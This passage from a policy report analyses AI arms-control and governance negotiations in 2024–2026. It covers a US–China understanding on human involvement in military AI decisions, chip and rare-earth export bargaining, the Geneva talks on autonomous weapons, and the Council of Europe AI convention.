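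Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). In the version Rediff (2026) quotes, he also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

The first limit covers every military decision, but a person could be "involved" just by approving a list of targets drawn up by software. The second is stricter but applies only to major actions, which Bessent didn't define. An autonomous drone that attacks a single vehicle might violate the first but not the second.

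It is also uncertain whether the leaders agreed to either. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks. China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". His remark is a recommendation and doesn't mention the military. The nuclear statement of 2024 covered much less, but both governments endorsed the same words.

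An enforceable version might be a large concession for China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. A rule that made a person review each decision would take away some of that speed. American commanders presumably want speed too.

### Chips are already part of another bargain

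The United States has allowed some chip sales to China under licence, including sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, without requiring China to accept any limit on AI in return. Many proposals for an AI treaty treat chips as the obvious thing for the United States to offer.

The relaxation of American chip controls belongs to a different set of exchanges. According to DigiChina, the United States and China pledged in October 2025 to avoid major escalations, especially in American chip controls and Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States then eased some chip controls, and China suspended its mineral controls until November 2026. Each side held back partly because the other could cut off something it needed, so this resembles coercive linkage more than logrolling.

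Beijing also delayed purchases of the H200s, Lee reports, while officials argued over whether American chips would make China more dependent. Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, but security officials wanted a domestic industry. If an American negotiator offered chips in exchange for a compute ceiling, the Chinese government might therefore value them less than its companies would.

When the United States grants licences without conditions, it also has less to offer later. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips, as Rediff reports. The United States could later offer to ease those restrictions as a concession, though nothing suggests that this was the reason for them.

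### Autonomous weapons: a ban, looser rules and a veto

The division between a strict limit and a weaker one is clearer in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers.

Many governments there favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban systems that can't comply with the laws of war, and the second would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. In this report's terms, the first tier is the core limit. The second is a concession by those who want a broader ban, because it would let many autonomous weapons stay legal.

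Governments and campaigners draw the line between the tiers in very different places:

- The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable systems and any that directly target people, and to restrict all others.
- One delegation to the talks wanted to ban systems that don't allow meaningful human control, as well as unpredictable ones, according to Reaching Critical Will.
- China's 2022 working paper listed five features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody could stop them once launched. If a weapon needed all five to fall under the ban, the ban would cover almost nothing, since armies want to be able to stop their own weapons.
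- The United States and Russia oppose binding rules for either tier. At the convention's previous review in 2021, the Americans preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law, and Russia didn't want its hands tied in advance, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

During one week of meetings in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In September the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed for lack of consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

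The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after five days. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

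They have two years to do it. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) says that the expert group will also recommend whether the result should be binding. The majority gave up immediate treaty negotiations, and the opponents accepted a process that has a deadline and might still lead to them. Neither side has conceded anything on the weapons themselves.

### What the consensus rule does to a package

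At Geneva in 1958, delegates could vote for a fishing zone and against the limit that came with it. The consensus rule prevents such a split, because any state that cares about one part can block the other until it gets both. The rule would help keep the two tiers in one package.

But it also means that the package must be worth at least the no-deal payoff to every member. Suppose that each of the 128 states has a 99% chance of accepting a strict text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is

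0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would be almost certain to pass. Real governments don't decide independently, and the problem is a few that are fairly sure to refuse. Drafters have to compensate those states or weaken the text until they stop objecting, and in November the drafters weakened the text.

Consensus can produce strict rules. In 1995, members of the same convention agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban doesn't cover other military lasers, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. The limit was narrow and strict, with a large exception, and it came before armies depended on the banned weapon. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so a ban on them may have to be narrower or come with a larger concession.

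The majority could also negotiate outside Geneva. A News reports that 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and the Assembly doesn't need consensus. Supporters of a ban could write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did. The United States and Russia would then have no veto over the wording, which may be one reason they accepted a process in Geneva at all. But such a treaty wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build the weapons, and its members might later want those weapons for the same reasons that Finland and Poland wanted mines again.

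### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The Council is separate from the European Union, which took part in the negotiations along with the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members.

The main dispute was over private companies. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover them much as it covered governments, while the United States and several others wanted it to apply mainly to public authorities. The final text requires every party to apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

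The convention doesn't cover national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention bans almost all reservations, but governments have little need for them because they can already choose how to treat companies and leave out their armies and intelligence services.

These concessions probably widened support. The first signatories, on 5 September 2024, included the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed within seven months. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it got none in its first year. American ratification looks unlikely under Trump, whose officials reject global governance of AI.

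Supporters of wide coverage got binding duties for public authorities in return. Governments must assess the risks of the AI systems they use, protect people from discrimination and give them a way to challenge serious violations of their rights. Those duties matter to someone wrongly denied a benefit by an automated system. But the convention doesn't ban any AI system or use. Each party is to consider whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it thinks are incompatible with human rights, and then decides for itself.

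### Which of these are the bargain?

The table answers the same questions for each case. Those answers and the conclusions after the table are judgements based on the public record. The governments don't describe their talks in these terms.

| Negotiation | Broad and weak part | Narrow and strict part | Who gave up what? | Were the parts tied together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | None | Human decision to use nuclear weapons, without inspections | Little on either side | No |
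| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Exchanges on risks, testing and incidents | None | Both promised to share some information | Announced together, but neither depends on the other |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Perhaps no autonomous major actions | Nothing that either has disclosed | No published text |
| Chips and rare earths, 2025–26 | Some exports in both directions | No limit on AI | Both relaxed controls | Loosely |
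| Autonomous weapons, two-tier approach | Regulation of most systems | Ban on some systems, not yet agreed | Supporters of a wider ban would let many weapons stay legal | Yes, if both tiers are in one protocol |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | General principles and flexible rules for companies | No named ban, only duties for public authorities | Supporters of wide coverage exempted security and let states choose for companies | Yes |

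None of these is yet a complete example of the bargain. The 2024 nuclear statement has a core limit but no concession in exchange for it. The US–China dialogue is a broad, weak agreement with no core limit, and so is the Shenzhen understanding unless the governments define "major" in writing. Supporters of the Council of Europe convention did make concessions, but they gained members in return rather than a strict limit.

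The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons comes closest to such a package because it bans some weapons and permits those outside the ban. But the United States and Russia are already free to build the permitted weapons, so they would lose little by refusing the treaty. They might value the permission more if the alternative were a wider ban that their allies had joined, or if their soldiers began to face autonomous weapons that the two governments wanted banned.
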